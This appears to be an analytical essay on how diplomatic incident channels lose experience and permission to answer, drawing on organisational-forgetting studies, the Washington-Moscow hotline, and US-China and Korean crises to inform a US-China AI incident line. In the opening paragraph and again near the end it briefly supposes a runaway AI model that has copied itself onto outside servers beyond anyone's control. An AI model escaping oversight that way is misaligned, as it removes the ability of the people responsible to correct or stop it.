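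Driving to a hospital is a fairly standard job, and paramedic training covers most of what a crew needs. Building an airliner depends on thousands of small tasks that workers learn mainly by doing them. An AI incident channel involves both kinds of work. Reading out an agreed form and confirming receipt is more like the ambulance run, and a new official could probably do it tolerably well. Working out with a foreign counterpart whether anyone still controls a model that has copied itself onto outside servers is more like building an airliner, but nobody has done it yet.

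David and Brachet draw on two older findings that individual skills lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that people lose tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as following a protocol, faster than other kinds. An official who has not used an incident procedure for two years would probably still get the steps right, but slowly, which is a problem for a line meant to save time. The problem is fairly easy to fix, since a short refresher restores this sort of skill.

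### People who leave

The main result from Mississippi is that companies forgot more through staff turnover than through fading skills. David and Brachet compared the past experience of paramedics who had stayed with a company with that of paramedics who had left. After a quarter, 77 per cent of the stayers' experience was still useful, a loss of 23 per cent, but only 37 per cent of the leavers' experience was still useful to the company. Leaving therefore added a loss of 40 points, nearly twice the loss from fading skills. Allowing for how experienced the average paramedic was, turnover accounted for about 62 per cent of all forgetting.

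At these rates, after a year the company still has 35 per cent of the experience of a paramedic who stayed but did no new runs, and 2 per cent of the experience of one who left. After 28 months the figures are about 9 per cent, which is low but might still be useful, and less than 0.01 per cent, which is practically nothing.

Earlier researchers mostly found no effect of turnover. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded that hiring and firing made no significant difference to the shipyards' productivity, and a 1995 study of 36 pizza shops also failed to confirm an effect. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, suspected that the data were too coarse, because a company may recover from a wave of new staff before the next monthly or yearly figure. They followed one production line shift by shift for about a year. The workers cut salted codfish with a fast mechanical saw, and newcomers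 worked slowly for fear of losing a finger. Three permanent employees ran the line in quiet months, and the company brought in others, many of them temporary, when demand rose. Productivity fell even as cumulative output grew, which a simple learning curve cannot explain.

Experience on the codfish line was diluted by new people, not forgotten. If three workers have a hundred shifts of practice each and six join with none, the average drops from 100 to 33. The same can happen to a delegation. A government that takes a dialogue more seriously will send more agencies to it, and most of the people in the room will then be new to it.

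Benkard describes a similar problem at Lockheed that is even closer to what happens in a foreign ministry. Under the company's contract with the machinists' union, senior workers could claim better jobs when they came open and, in a layoff, take the jobs of more junior workers. One vacancy could move as many as ten people, who all still worked for Lockheed but each had to learn a new job. Foreign ministries deliberately move diplomats to new posts every few years. An official who moves from the American desk to the embassy in Nairobi still works for the ministry but is lost to the channel, at least until someone contacts them.

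Staff rotation can quickly break up working relationships between two offices. Suppose that officials on both sides serve for exactly three years, with start dates spread evenly. After 28 months, 22 per cent of the people on each side are still in post. A working relationship needs both of its members, and the chance that both are still there is 22 per cent of 22 per cent, or about one in twenty. With two-year postings, no pairs would be left. If people leave independently of each other, pairs break up twice as fast as individuals leave. This is a good reason to expect a channel between two governments to decay faster than the office at either end.

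### Keeping knowledge outside people's heads

An organisation can partly protect what it knows by storing it somewhere other than in its staff. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, past lessons are held in employees' minds and working relationships, but also in files, databases and the way an organisation does its work.

The best recent evidence that organisations can limit the harm from losing staff comes from the US government. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, studied information technology projects at 94 federal agencies between the 2015 and 2021 fiscal years. Projects ran late when agencies lost IT staff, but the delays were smaller where a chief information officer had central authority over the work and where the agency had standardised its tasks. Both helped most when people left voluntarily or when the person leaving was a manager.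 The finding about managers is relevant to diplomatic channels, since losing an envoy is much like losing a manager. However, the study is observational, and agencies that standardise their work may be better run in other ways. A diplomatic channel also depends on a foreign government, whose staff may have changed as well, while an IT project does not.

Congress's auditors reported in *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2004) that the median chief information officer had stayed about two years, while officials in the job most often said it took three to five years to become effective. If the same were true of the people who run an AI dialogue, the typical official would leave before becoming effective, and it would matter little how slowly individuals forgot what they had learned.

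Recent cuts in Washington have made this worse. Government Executive's *Federal workforce losses are mounting, and agencies need a plan* (2025), a commentary by a former personnel chief at the tax service, put the expected departures from the federal government at roughly 300,000. More than a third were in three departments, including the Pentagon, which runs the military lines to Beijing, and the Treasury, which now leads the AI talks. According to the commentary, the losses also fell hard on foreign service staff with decades of experience.

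Written rules can only partly replace experienced people. A blog post by kingcnut retells Hidalgo's story of Moses Brown, who owned a cotton-spinning machine in New England in the early days of the industry. Two Scotsmen had built it after seeing the English original, but it had faults, and Brown did not know how to mend or run it. He got his mill working when Samuel Slater arrived, having operated such machines in England. A new official who inherits the previous delegation's binder is in a similar position. The binder contains the definition of a reportable incident, but probably not which point the other side refused to discuss in the corridor, or why a clause came out so vague.

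### Dormant relationships

Contacts between people fade too. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013), a survey of the subject, lists decaying social networks among the ways organisations lose knowledge, alongside departing staff, mislaid records and obsolete technology. It cites a 2002 study by the sociologist Ronald Burt, who followed bankers in a large firm over several years. The ties that decayed fastest were bridges, meaning ties between people whose colleagues otherwise had nothing to do with each other. Most of these had gone a year later. Ordinary ties last longer because mutual colleagues keep bringing the two people together. A tie between an American official and a Chinese one is a clear example of a bridge, so on Burt's evidence it should be among the first to decay.

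Working relationships can survive a loss of contact, however. In a 2011 study, Daniel Levin, Jorge Walter and Keith Murnighan asked executives on part-time business degrees to get back in touch with former work contacts and consult them about a current project. The advice compared well with what the executives got from people they were still seeing. The old contacts had fresh ideas from what they had done in the meantime, and where the relationship had once been strong, the trust remained.

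This is the most encouraging evidence for reviving a channel quickly, and it suggests a simple precaution: keeping a list of everyone who has ever taken part and where they are now. A retired negotiator who can ring a former counterpart and get a friendly answer might be worth weeks of official preparation. But the finding about trust applies to ties that were strong before they lapsed, and a single day's meeting between two delegations in Geneva is unlikely to have produced many of those. The unofficial dialogues that have gone on for years are more likely to have done so.

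The executives' situation also differs from a diplomat's because their old contacts had no reason to hold anything back and did not need permission to reply. A Chinese official who receives a warm message from an American acquaintance during a crisis has to consider who else will read it. The two may well still trust each other but may not be able to act on that trust. Retired officials and academics have a little more freedom, though perhaps not much more in China.

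### Relearning

People usually relearn things faster than they learned them. In the standard demonstration, from the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later learned the same lists again. Relearning took him less time, even after a month, when he could recall very little of a list unaided. He had retained some of the first learning that a recall test would have missed.

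The forgetting equation leaves out the possibility that relearning is quicker than learning from scratch. In the model, an organisation that has fallen back to 20 per cent of its old experience is in the same position as one that has just climbed to that level for the first time. If relearning is quicker, an organisation could return to normal sooner than the percentages in the table suggest.

But only the person who did the original learning gets this saving, so a government benefits only if it sends back the same people. Neither Washington nor Beijing put its Geneva leads in charge of the 2026 talks. Lockheed's production picked up from 1978, but for about two years after the -500 came in, the labour needed to build each aircraft kept rising. A company in that position has a smaller group of experienced workers teaching new ones while it tries to meet its orders, so it can perform worse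 early in a recovery than during the slump.

### Trust between strangers

If the experienced officials are unavailable, the two governments would have to rely on people who have never met. That works in some settings. In 1996 Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer described "swift trust" in temporary groups such as film crews, where strangers start difficult work together almost at once. Crew members have no time to get to know each other, so they rely on roles instead. A camera operator trusts the sound engineer because sound engineers generally know their job, and because both will need a good reputation for the next film.

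Some of this could carry over to technical staff. An American and a Chinese engineer who both test AI models would recognise each other's competence within an hour, and might care what the other thought of their work. The mechanism works less well between officials of rival powers, because each knows that the other's role is to serve the other government. Members of a film crew also want to make the same film. Two governments facing a runaway model might share a goal too, but if one suspects the other of releasing the model on purpose, assigned roles will make the suspicion worse.

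### What carries over to diplomacy

None of the measured rates comes from diplomacy. The closest research is Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), *The Dynamics of Organizational Forgetting*, which studied international business alliances, where two organisations from different countries also have to learn to work together. It used case studies to develop a theory of how and why organisations forget, but does not give a monthly rate of loss.

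A rate of forgetting measured in a factory is hard to apply to an incident channel, first because a channel has no output to count. Ships and ambulance runs come in large numbers, so an economist can track how the hours per unit change, but an incident channel may go ten years without an incident. The nearest equivalent would be the time it takes to get a competent and authorised answer to a practice message. A government could measure that, and the result would be a far better guide than anything in the table.

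How much a dialogue retains also depends on how much it had built up. The official AI dialogue had met only once when it lapsed. At Thompson's lowest positive rate it would have kept 43 per cent of what that meeting built, and at 25 per cent a month practically none, but the difference hardly matters when the starting amount is so small. The 2026 talks probably had so little to build on mainly because the 2024 talks had built so little. The rates matter much more when a dialogue breaks off after several years of regular meetings. The loss of long-standing contacts among scientists is an example.

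A channel also loses its experience unevenly. David and Brachet describe a company's stock of experience as declining gradually between runs and dropping suddenly whenever an experienced person leaves. Most of a channel's loss comes from these drops. Until the change of government in Washington, the American officials who had been in Geneva mostly needed a refresher. After it, their offices were disappearing. An average monthly rate of loss over the whole 28 months would describe neither period. A two-year lapse with the staff in place may therefore do less harm than a three-month lapse that includes an inauguration.

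Benkard found that only about 70 per cent of experience carried over between two versions of a Lockheed airliner, one of which had a shorter fuselage. If knowledge of AI carried over as well from one generation of models to the next, and officials forgot at Lockheed's rate, a 28-month gap would leave them with 70 per cent of 32 per cent, or about 22 per cent, of their useful knowledge. The AI models of 2024 and 2026 differ much more than the two airliners did, so the true figure for technical matters is presumably lower. But David and Brachet point out that when new technology makes old experience obsolete, an organisation loses less by replacing the people who had it. A delegation that has to learn about a new generation of models anyway may do nearly as well with new technical experts as with the old ones.

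The old delegation also knew things that stay true through several generations of AI, such as how a Chinese ministry clears a reply, who in Washington can get a decision on a Saturday, and which words caused trouble last time. These are also the things people are least likely to write down. If a government can keep only a few members of a lapsed dialogue within reach, it should probably choose the ones who knew how the other side worked, and recruit new model testers.

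As a rough guess, an office that keeps its staff, its files and a clear owner for the subject might lose 3 to 6 per cent of its experience a month, in line with Lockheed and the revised shipyard figures. An office that rotates people without a handover could easily lose more than the 11 per cent lost by the ambulance companies, which were still doing the work. If a relationship between two such offices depends on both keeping their experience, it would weaken about twice as fast as either office alone.

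The model does not fit permission to answer, which has no retention rate because leaders give it or take it away by decision.

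## How the US-Soviet hotline was kept ready between crises

Shipyards and ambulance companies lose skills when their work slows down, but the Washington-Moscow hotline stayed ready with very little real work. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count only 11 known episodes in which American or Soviet leaders used it during the Cold War. Messages still got through in minutes when it mattered, largely because the crews at each end sent each other practice texts every day.

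### Twelve hours in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a 3,000-word message with his first terms for a settlement. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the blog Electrospaces, or more than 12, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). By the time the White House had drafted a reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Both leaders ended up communicating through the media because it was quicker. The hotline's teleprinters, at 66 words a minute, would have typed Khrushchev's message in about 45 minutes.

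Simon and Simon trace the idea of a direct line to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, proposed it to American officials. Washington formally suggested a line in April 1962 and the Soviets submitted a draft treaty in June, but the talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed both sides that they needed a direct line. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line 71 days later, on 30 August, ten months after the crisis.

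### Who did what

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each government to keep its end of the hotline working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. Each also had to name an agency to maintain its end and pass messages on time. The two agencies could agree on operating instructions directly, which gave their technicians standing permission to talk to each other even when their leaders fell out.

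The two sides chose written text because a phone call forces an immediate answer, and a hasty or mistranslated reply could make a crisis worse. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated, to keep the nuances of the original. Each government therefore supplied the other with four teleprinters in its own alphabet and a year's spare parts.

To keep messages secret, the two governments bought a commercial Norwegian cipher machine that cost about $1,000, so neither had to reveal its own encryption methods. The machine combined each message with a tape of random characters that the operators used once and destroyed. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and had its embassy deliver them in the other capital. The line could not run for long without these deliveries, so keeping it working required a small amount of routine contact.

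The main American terminal was in the Pentagon. Six two-person teams, each led by an officer who served as presidential translator, worked there in eight-hour shifts. When a real message came in, the crew locked the doors and answered directly to the president. The translator read the Russian at sight and decided whether it was urgent enough to phone the president with an oral translation. A rough written translation followed, then an official one prepared with the State Department.

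### Poems every hour

Between crises, operators tested the line around the clock, with Washington sending a message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. The messages had to avoid politics, so the operators sent poems, short stories and passages about nature or music. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* reports that the Pentagon often sent baseball scores, while the Kremlin preferred Russian classics.

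The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period calls a Soviet message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one. If the crews kept to the hourly schedule from the start, they had exchanged about 33,000 tests by then. Other accounts say the Americans used the line on the day of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but even so, the leaders had barely used it in nearly four years.

Because a message was due every hour, a crew would notice a fault quickly. This mattered because the cable was easy to damage. A Danish bulldozer operator once cut it, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. A radio circuit through Tangier served as the backup. The tests also gave the translators regular practice in reading Russian. None of this was very expensive. One contract for technical and Russian-language support at the American satellite station cost $8.4 million over five years. It required the station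 to be available more than 99.97 per cent of the time, which allows less than three hours of failure a year.

The tests missed two problems that came to light on the first day of real use. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon, not in the White House as he had assumed, and had to order a hurried connection. Then the American operators, unsure how to address the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked their counterparts in Moscow, who told them "Comrade Kosygin". President Johnson's first message used that form of address. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in a *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The crews had practised sending text between the terminals thousands of times, but apparently nobody had practised getting a message to the president or writing one on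 his behalf.

### Upgrades

In 1971 the two governments agreed to move the line from cable to satellite. The agreement's annex required the original circuits to keep running until the satellite link entered service, which happened in January 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps and charts as well as text. Technicians installed them in 1985 and ran them alongside the teleprinters until 1988, when the teleprinters were switched off. Since January 2008 the leaders' messages have gone by e-mail over a dedicated network, with a chat function for the operators.

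During each upgrade, the engineers confirmed that the new equipment worked before they retired the old, so the hotline never had to shut down. The crews also learned the new machines while they still had the old ones to fall back on. This overlap may be the hotline's most useful precedent for an AI channel, whose reporting forms will need replacing far more often than a teleprinter did.

### What the leaders sent, and how long a reply took

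Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 hotline messages during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June, and Johnson replied at 8:57, according to the Johnson presidential library's notes on the *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ*.

The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced into Syria, a Soviet ally. Kosygin wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours, Moscow would act independently and might take military measures. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records the operators' notations, from which the morning can be broken down. All figures are in minutes.

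| Soviet message sent | Transmission | Translation and delivery to Johnson | Until Johnson approved a reply | Until the reply went out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | 4 | 13 | 25 | 9 | 51 |
| 9:44 a.m. | 8 | 13 | 45 | 8 | 74 |
| 11:31 a.m. | 3 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 27 |

Transmission took only a tenth of the total time. Johnson and his advisers spent more than half the time deciding what to write, even though they were already together in the White House Situation Room.

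Nixon first used the line during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. He had waited 72 hours for an answer to an earlier approach, and at 11:30 a.m. on 12 December he sent a one-page message urging Moscow to act quickly. A brief reply came 17 and a half hours later, at 5 a.m. the next day, saying that the Soviets were still clarifying the circumstances in India. A note to the *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon* records that Nixon's aide Alexander Haig passed this on to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, commenting that they were "still in a holding pattern". A substantive reply came only early on 14 December, when Moscow relayed India's assurance that it had no plans to seize West Pakistani territory.

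Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, which Time excerpted, that the hotline was slower than the Soviet embassy's communications. The White House used it because it conveyed urgency. The line would lose that effect if leaders used it for everyday business, so there is reason to keep practice messages separate from political ones. Moscow seems to have come to share this view. When President Carter later sent the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a personal message over the hotline, the Soviets considered it an improper use.

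In the 1973 Middle East war, Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October to protest against Israeli violations of a ceasefire. The *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon answered 34 minutes later. The next evening Brezhnev sent what Kissinger called one of the most serious challenges a Soviet leader had made to an American president. The archived copy of that *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* has no hotline marking and comes from the files of Kissinger's private channel with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. If Brezhnev sent it through that channel, the gravest message of the war bypassed the hotline because a well-used personal channel was available. A few days later the two leaders used the hotline again to discuss food and medical supplies for an Egyptian army that Israel had cut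 off.

Brezhnev answered Carter's message about Afghanistan quickly, but the exchange changed nothing. On Friday 28 December 1979 Carter demanded that the Soviets withdraw their troops, and the White House had Brezhnev's reply early on Saturday (UPI, 1979). The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, formally approved the text that day. In the version held by the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, Brezhnev wrote that it was impossible to agree with Carter's assessment in any way.

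Reply times on the same line ranged from 27 minutes to most of two days, depending on how long each government took to decide. In 1967 the Politburo was in session throughout the Six-Day War, so the people who could authorise a Soviet message were already in one place.

These are only the exchanges that historians can date. Electrospaces also lists uses over Cyprus in 1974, Poland in 1981 and Lebanon in 1982, among others. There is no official list, and under a 1985 presidential directive only the president could decide whether to disclose that the line had been used.

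### Did it help?

Two weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, and told him that they had "managed to alleviate the situation" by using the hotline. Simon and Simon went through the Soviet messages one by one and only partly agree.

Simon and Simon point out that the hotline stayed silent for the three weeks before the 1967 war, when it might have done the most good. Kosygin's first message could have waited a few hours, and it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Jordan and Syria were already fighting. They suspect that the Politburo had prepared the text in advance and sent it to buy time. Their evidence is circumstantial, but the evidence that the message was a response to an emergency is also weak.

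The hotline also carried threats as fast as reassurance. After Kosygin's ultimatum of 10 June, McNamara suggested turning the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Johnson agreed. According to Harold Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, the CIA director, Richard Helms, expected Soviet submarines to report the turn to Moscow at once. Helms remembered that people in the room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. Kosygin could have sent the same threat through an ambassador, so the hotline was not solely responsible for the alarm. Other factors also contributed to the calm that followed. Johnson chose not to answer with threats of his own, and Thompson recalled that the tension eased once the televised Security Council proceedings showed that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect.

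A fast line between leaders can also outpace their governments' other communications. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire together with a withdrawal, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to respond. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire alone, a worse deal for Moscow than the one Johnson had offered. "The Russians suffered from a communications problem," Thompson concluded. On 10 June a KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react if the Soviets intervened, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time the two met.

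The best evidence in the hotline's favour is from 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty. Johnson sent aircraft towards the scene and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why. Kosygin learned of the attack from this message and told Egypt. American diplomats were also informing the Soviets through the embassies, but by the time that news reached him, Soviet commanders might have seen the planes and drawn their own conclusions. Thompson thought this was exactly the right use of the hotline and that it made a big impression in Moscow. Johnson also used the hotline to complain about Soviet press reports that American planes had joined the fighting. The same complaint had achieved little through ordinary diplomats, but this time Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, found no support for the story, and dropped it.

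The line probably reduced the risk of a misunderstanding over military movements and made complaints harder to ignore, but did little for negotiation. Its value in the kind of accident Kennedy had in mind is much harder to judge. According to Electrospaces, neither side seems to have used it in November 1979, when American warning systems falsely indicated a full Soviet missile attack, or during the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which the Soviets feared was cover for a real one. In the known cases, the leaders were mostly writing about other countries' wars. Governments using an AI incident line would have to admit that their own systems had gone wrong, which is more awkward, and the hotline's history provides almost no evidence on whether they would.

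### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers came closer to that kind of reporting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set them up in both capitals, and they opened in 1988. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the hotline is for heads of government, while the centres exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require.

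Treaty notifications test parts of a channel that test messages such as poems cannot. To send one, an officer has to recognise that something reportable has happened, choose the right type of notice and fill it in, and someone at the other end has to understand it. The treaty already specifies what each side must report, so nobody needs the leadership's permission each time. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the two sides told each other when individual launchers entered or left service and where heavy bombers were. The Russian International Affairs Council describes this traffic as continuous.

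The weakness of the arrangement is that the practice depended on the New START treaty. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that in early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped the notifications, and Washington responded in kind. The notifications had already been stopped for three years when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally.

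It is unclear how much the two centres still send each other. Hours after the treaty expired, the Pentagon said that the two countries had agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The dialogue gives senior officers a way to talk but does not replace the daily notices. In August the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's warning of long-range missile and space launches, and the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal, the state broadcaster RT (2026) reported. The hotline's test messages, such as baseball scores, are less exposed to such disputes because the end of an arms treaty gives neither side a reason to stop sending them.

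## Why working lines have gone unanswered

The two Koreas kept their lines ready much as Washington and Moscow did. Liaison officers on each side of the border called each other twice a day to confirm that the connection worked. On 9 June 2020 the North Koreans stopped answering, although the equipment still worked. The daily calls revealed the cutoff at once but could not prevent it, because North Korea's leaders had ordered it.

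In cases like this, reviving the channel means getting permission to answer. Disputes between the United States and China provide the most precisely dated evidence of how long that takes.

### Hainan, April 2001

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese naval airfield, where the authorities detained its 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

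The two presidents had a direct phone link by then, but Pacific Forum notes that they did not use it. Instead the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, asked for a meeting at the foreign ministry in Beijing. Accounts differ on how long he waited. Pacific Forum says that China answered no calls for 24 hours. In an oral history from ADST (2016), which collects American diplomats' memoirs, Darryl Johnson remembered a wait of almost 12 hours, ending with a meeting at 7 p.m. Johnson ran the State Department's daily conference calls on the crisis. If he was right about 7 p.m., the wait was just under ten hours, since the planes collided after 9 a.m.

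Some of the delay had ordinary causes. Johnson thought the ministry had no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations centre, and he heard later that most of China's leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, got the news from his ambassador to France in an airport lounge in Nice. Tang (2009) recalls in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* that he did not reach Beijing until the morning of 3 April.

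Once the two sides were talking, the Americans found that the ministry could not speak for the armed forces. The ministry said the Americans could see the crew on the second day, but the officers on Hainan refused. The American defence attaché got in to see the crew at around midnight on 3 April, 63 hours after the collision. An AI contact point in one Chinese ministry could have the same trouble with a model that belonged to the military.

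It is less clear who in Beijing could make decisions. President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America on 4 April, and Johnson believed that Jiang had delegated the matter to nobody and that the process almost stopped until he came home around 9 April. But Tang writes in his memoir that before leaving, Jiang put Hu Jintao, later his successor, in charge and told Tang to take personal responsibility. Tang's account fits the dates better, because Jiang was not due back until 17 April, several days after the governments had settled. Secretary of State Colin Powell also exchanged letters during the trip with Vice Premier Qian Qichen, who was travelling with Jiang.

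The two governments also disagreed about what to discuss first. Washington wanted the crew back and treated the collision as an accident whose facts experts could establish. Prueher, a former naval aviator, told the Chinese that a slow propeller plane could not have overtaken a jet. Tang told him that treating the collision as a technical matter was a mistake, and that China would release nobody until the Americans apologised. Tang also resented a statement the US Pacific Command had posted online six hours after the collision, which did not mention the missing Chinese pilot. Johnson recalled that Washington had gone public because its private requests had gone unanswered. The Chinese complained to Johnson that the matter belonged at a much higher level, perhaps between the presidents.

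Two weeks later, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage was asked why the president had not telephoned Jiang. He said that attempts at high-level contact had failed, adding, "It's sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone" (PBS, *Richard Armitage*).

The American and Chinese militaries had their own telephone line by March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Washington called. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, told Fortune. Officials from the two sides spoke about 24 hours later.

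### The suspension of August 2022

On 5 August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing announced eight countermeasures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) begins with three cancellations: the talks between regional ("theatre") commanders, the defence policy talks, and the meetings on safety at sea and in the air under a 1998 maritime agreement. Beijing also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants and on criminal cases. It was treating the military talks as one of several things it could withhold.

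China did not include the defence hotline among the channels it cancelled or suspended during the Pelosi crisis, but the Pentagon's calls still did not get through. On 4 February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the hotline, but Wei declined. Five days later, China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talking. Washington had also just cancelled its secretary of state's visit to Beijing. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister again until 16 April 2024.

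Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Their top generals spoke by video on 21 December (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2023). Defence policy talks followed at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024, and an official told Navy Times (2024) that a quarter of the meetings was spent scheduling other talks. The maritime safety group met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

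The theatre commanders were the last to talk. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, and General Wu Yanan, whose command covers the South China Sea, held a video call on 9 September 2024. Smith (2024), in *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander*, describes the call as a result of the summit ten months earlier. It may not have revived an earlier channel, because The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* calls it the first direct talk ever between the two commanders responsible for those waters. CBS News' *U.S. and Chinese military commanders hold rare phone call*, however, calls it the first for several years. Paparo had taken up his post only in May, which could explain part of the delay.

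The Pentagon noted that the policy talks were last held in September 2021. The maritime group last met that December, so both channels had been idle for months when Beijing cancelled them. Each went about 28 months between meetings, as long as the AI dialogue went between its meetings in Geneva and New York.

When the policy talks resumed in September 2024, eight months after the previous round, Michael Chase still led the American side, but his Chinese counterpart was a different general.

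### Korea, India and Pakistan

North Korea cut its lines to the South in June 2020 in anger at activists sending leaflets over the border. The two governments reopened them on 27 July 2021, after their leaders exchanged letters. Two weeks later the North stopped answering again, this time over American and South Korean military exercises. At the end of September Kim Jong Un said he would restore the lines in early October, and North Korean officers answered on 4 October. They stopped again on 7 April 2023 and have not answered since. By the end of that year Kim had given up the goal of reunification and was calling the South a hostile state.

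South Korea's government now favours conciliation, but that has not been enough to restore the lines. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung said that the emergency hotlines and all other channels were cut, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026). On 21 September a land mine in the Demilitarized Zone injured three South Korean soldiers. South Korea's military and the US-led UN Command, which oversees the armistice, concluded that the North had planted it deliberately, which the North denied. The Korea Herald's *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general then asked for military lines to reopen, to avoid accidents and miscalculation.

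The UN Command could still reach the North's military. It was trying to arrange talks about the mines and the exact position of the border, but the effort stalled after Seoul publicly demanded an apology, according to sources quoted by Kim (2026) in *Seoul's demand for mine apology derailed push for North Korea talks*. As in 2001, an argument over an apology got in the way of practical talks, although this time the injured side lost the contact.

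India and Pakistan have a line between their directors of military operations. On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. By India's account, its director then tried to reach his counterpart, who refused to talk and promised a severe response. Three days later the Pakistani director called at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and the two agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. American officials had been pressing both governments, and India and Pakistan still disagree about who first asked for a ceasefire. The line therefore deserves little credit for the decision to stop, but the directors used it to arrange the ceasefire with 85 minutes' notice.

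### How long the silences lasted

For the cancelled US-China talks, the silence in the table is measured from the cancellation, not from the last meeting. In 2001 and 2009, nobody announced a decision to resume talks.

| Channel | Contact lost | Decision to resume | First real contact | Silence | From decision to contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US embassy and Chinese foreign ministry | 1 April 2001 | – | 1 April 2001 | 10 hours | – |
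| US-China defence contacts, ship incident | March 2009 | – | a day later | 24 hours | – |
| US and Chinese top generals | August 2022 | 15 Nov 2023 | 21 Dec 2023 | 16 months | 36 days |
| US-China defence policy talks | 5 Aug 2022 | 15 Nov 2023 | 8 Jan 2024 | 17 months | 54 days |
| US-China maritime safety talks | 5 Aug 2022 | 15 Nov 2023 | 3 April 2024 | 20 months | 140 days |
| US and Chinese theatre commanders | 5 Aug 2022 | 15 Nov 2023 | 9 Sept 2024 | 25 months | 299 days |
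| US and Chinese defence ministers | 4 Feb 2023 | 15 Nov 2023 | 16 April 2024 | 14 months | 153 days |
| Korean lines, leaflets | 9 June 2020 | 27 July 2021 | 27 July 2021 | 13 months | same day |
| Korean lines, exercises | 10 Aug 2021 | 29 Sept 2021 | 4 Oct 2021 | 55 days | 5 days |
| Korean lines, latest cut | 7 April 2023 | none | none | over 3½ years | – |
| India-Pakistan military operations line | 7 May 2025 | 10 May 2025 | 10 May 2025 | 3 days | same day |

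The Korean and South Asian phone lines came back within days of leaders deciding to resume them, because the operators were still at their posts and needed only an order. The US-China contacts took between one and ten months. Logistics can explain only part of that delay, because only two of the contacts were meetings, which need delegations and an agenda, and the theatre commanders' video call took longest. Nobody seems to have treated any of these contacts as urgent, so they would presumably have resumed faster in an emergency. But the phone lines were also simpler, and their operators did not have to assess anything as unfamiliar as a runaway AI model.

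The longest wait was usually for the decision to resume contact. The US-China policy talks stopped for 17 months after Beijing cancelled them, and 15 of those months passed before Biden and Xi met. A government planning to revive an AI channel in a crisis cannot control that decision, because it depends on the other side's leaders, who may see the crisis as a reason to stay silent.

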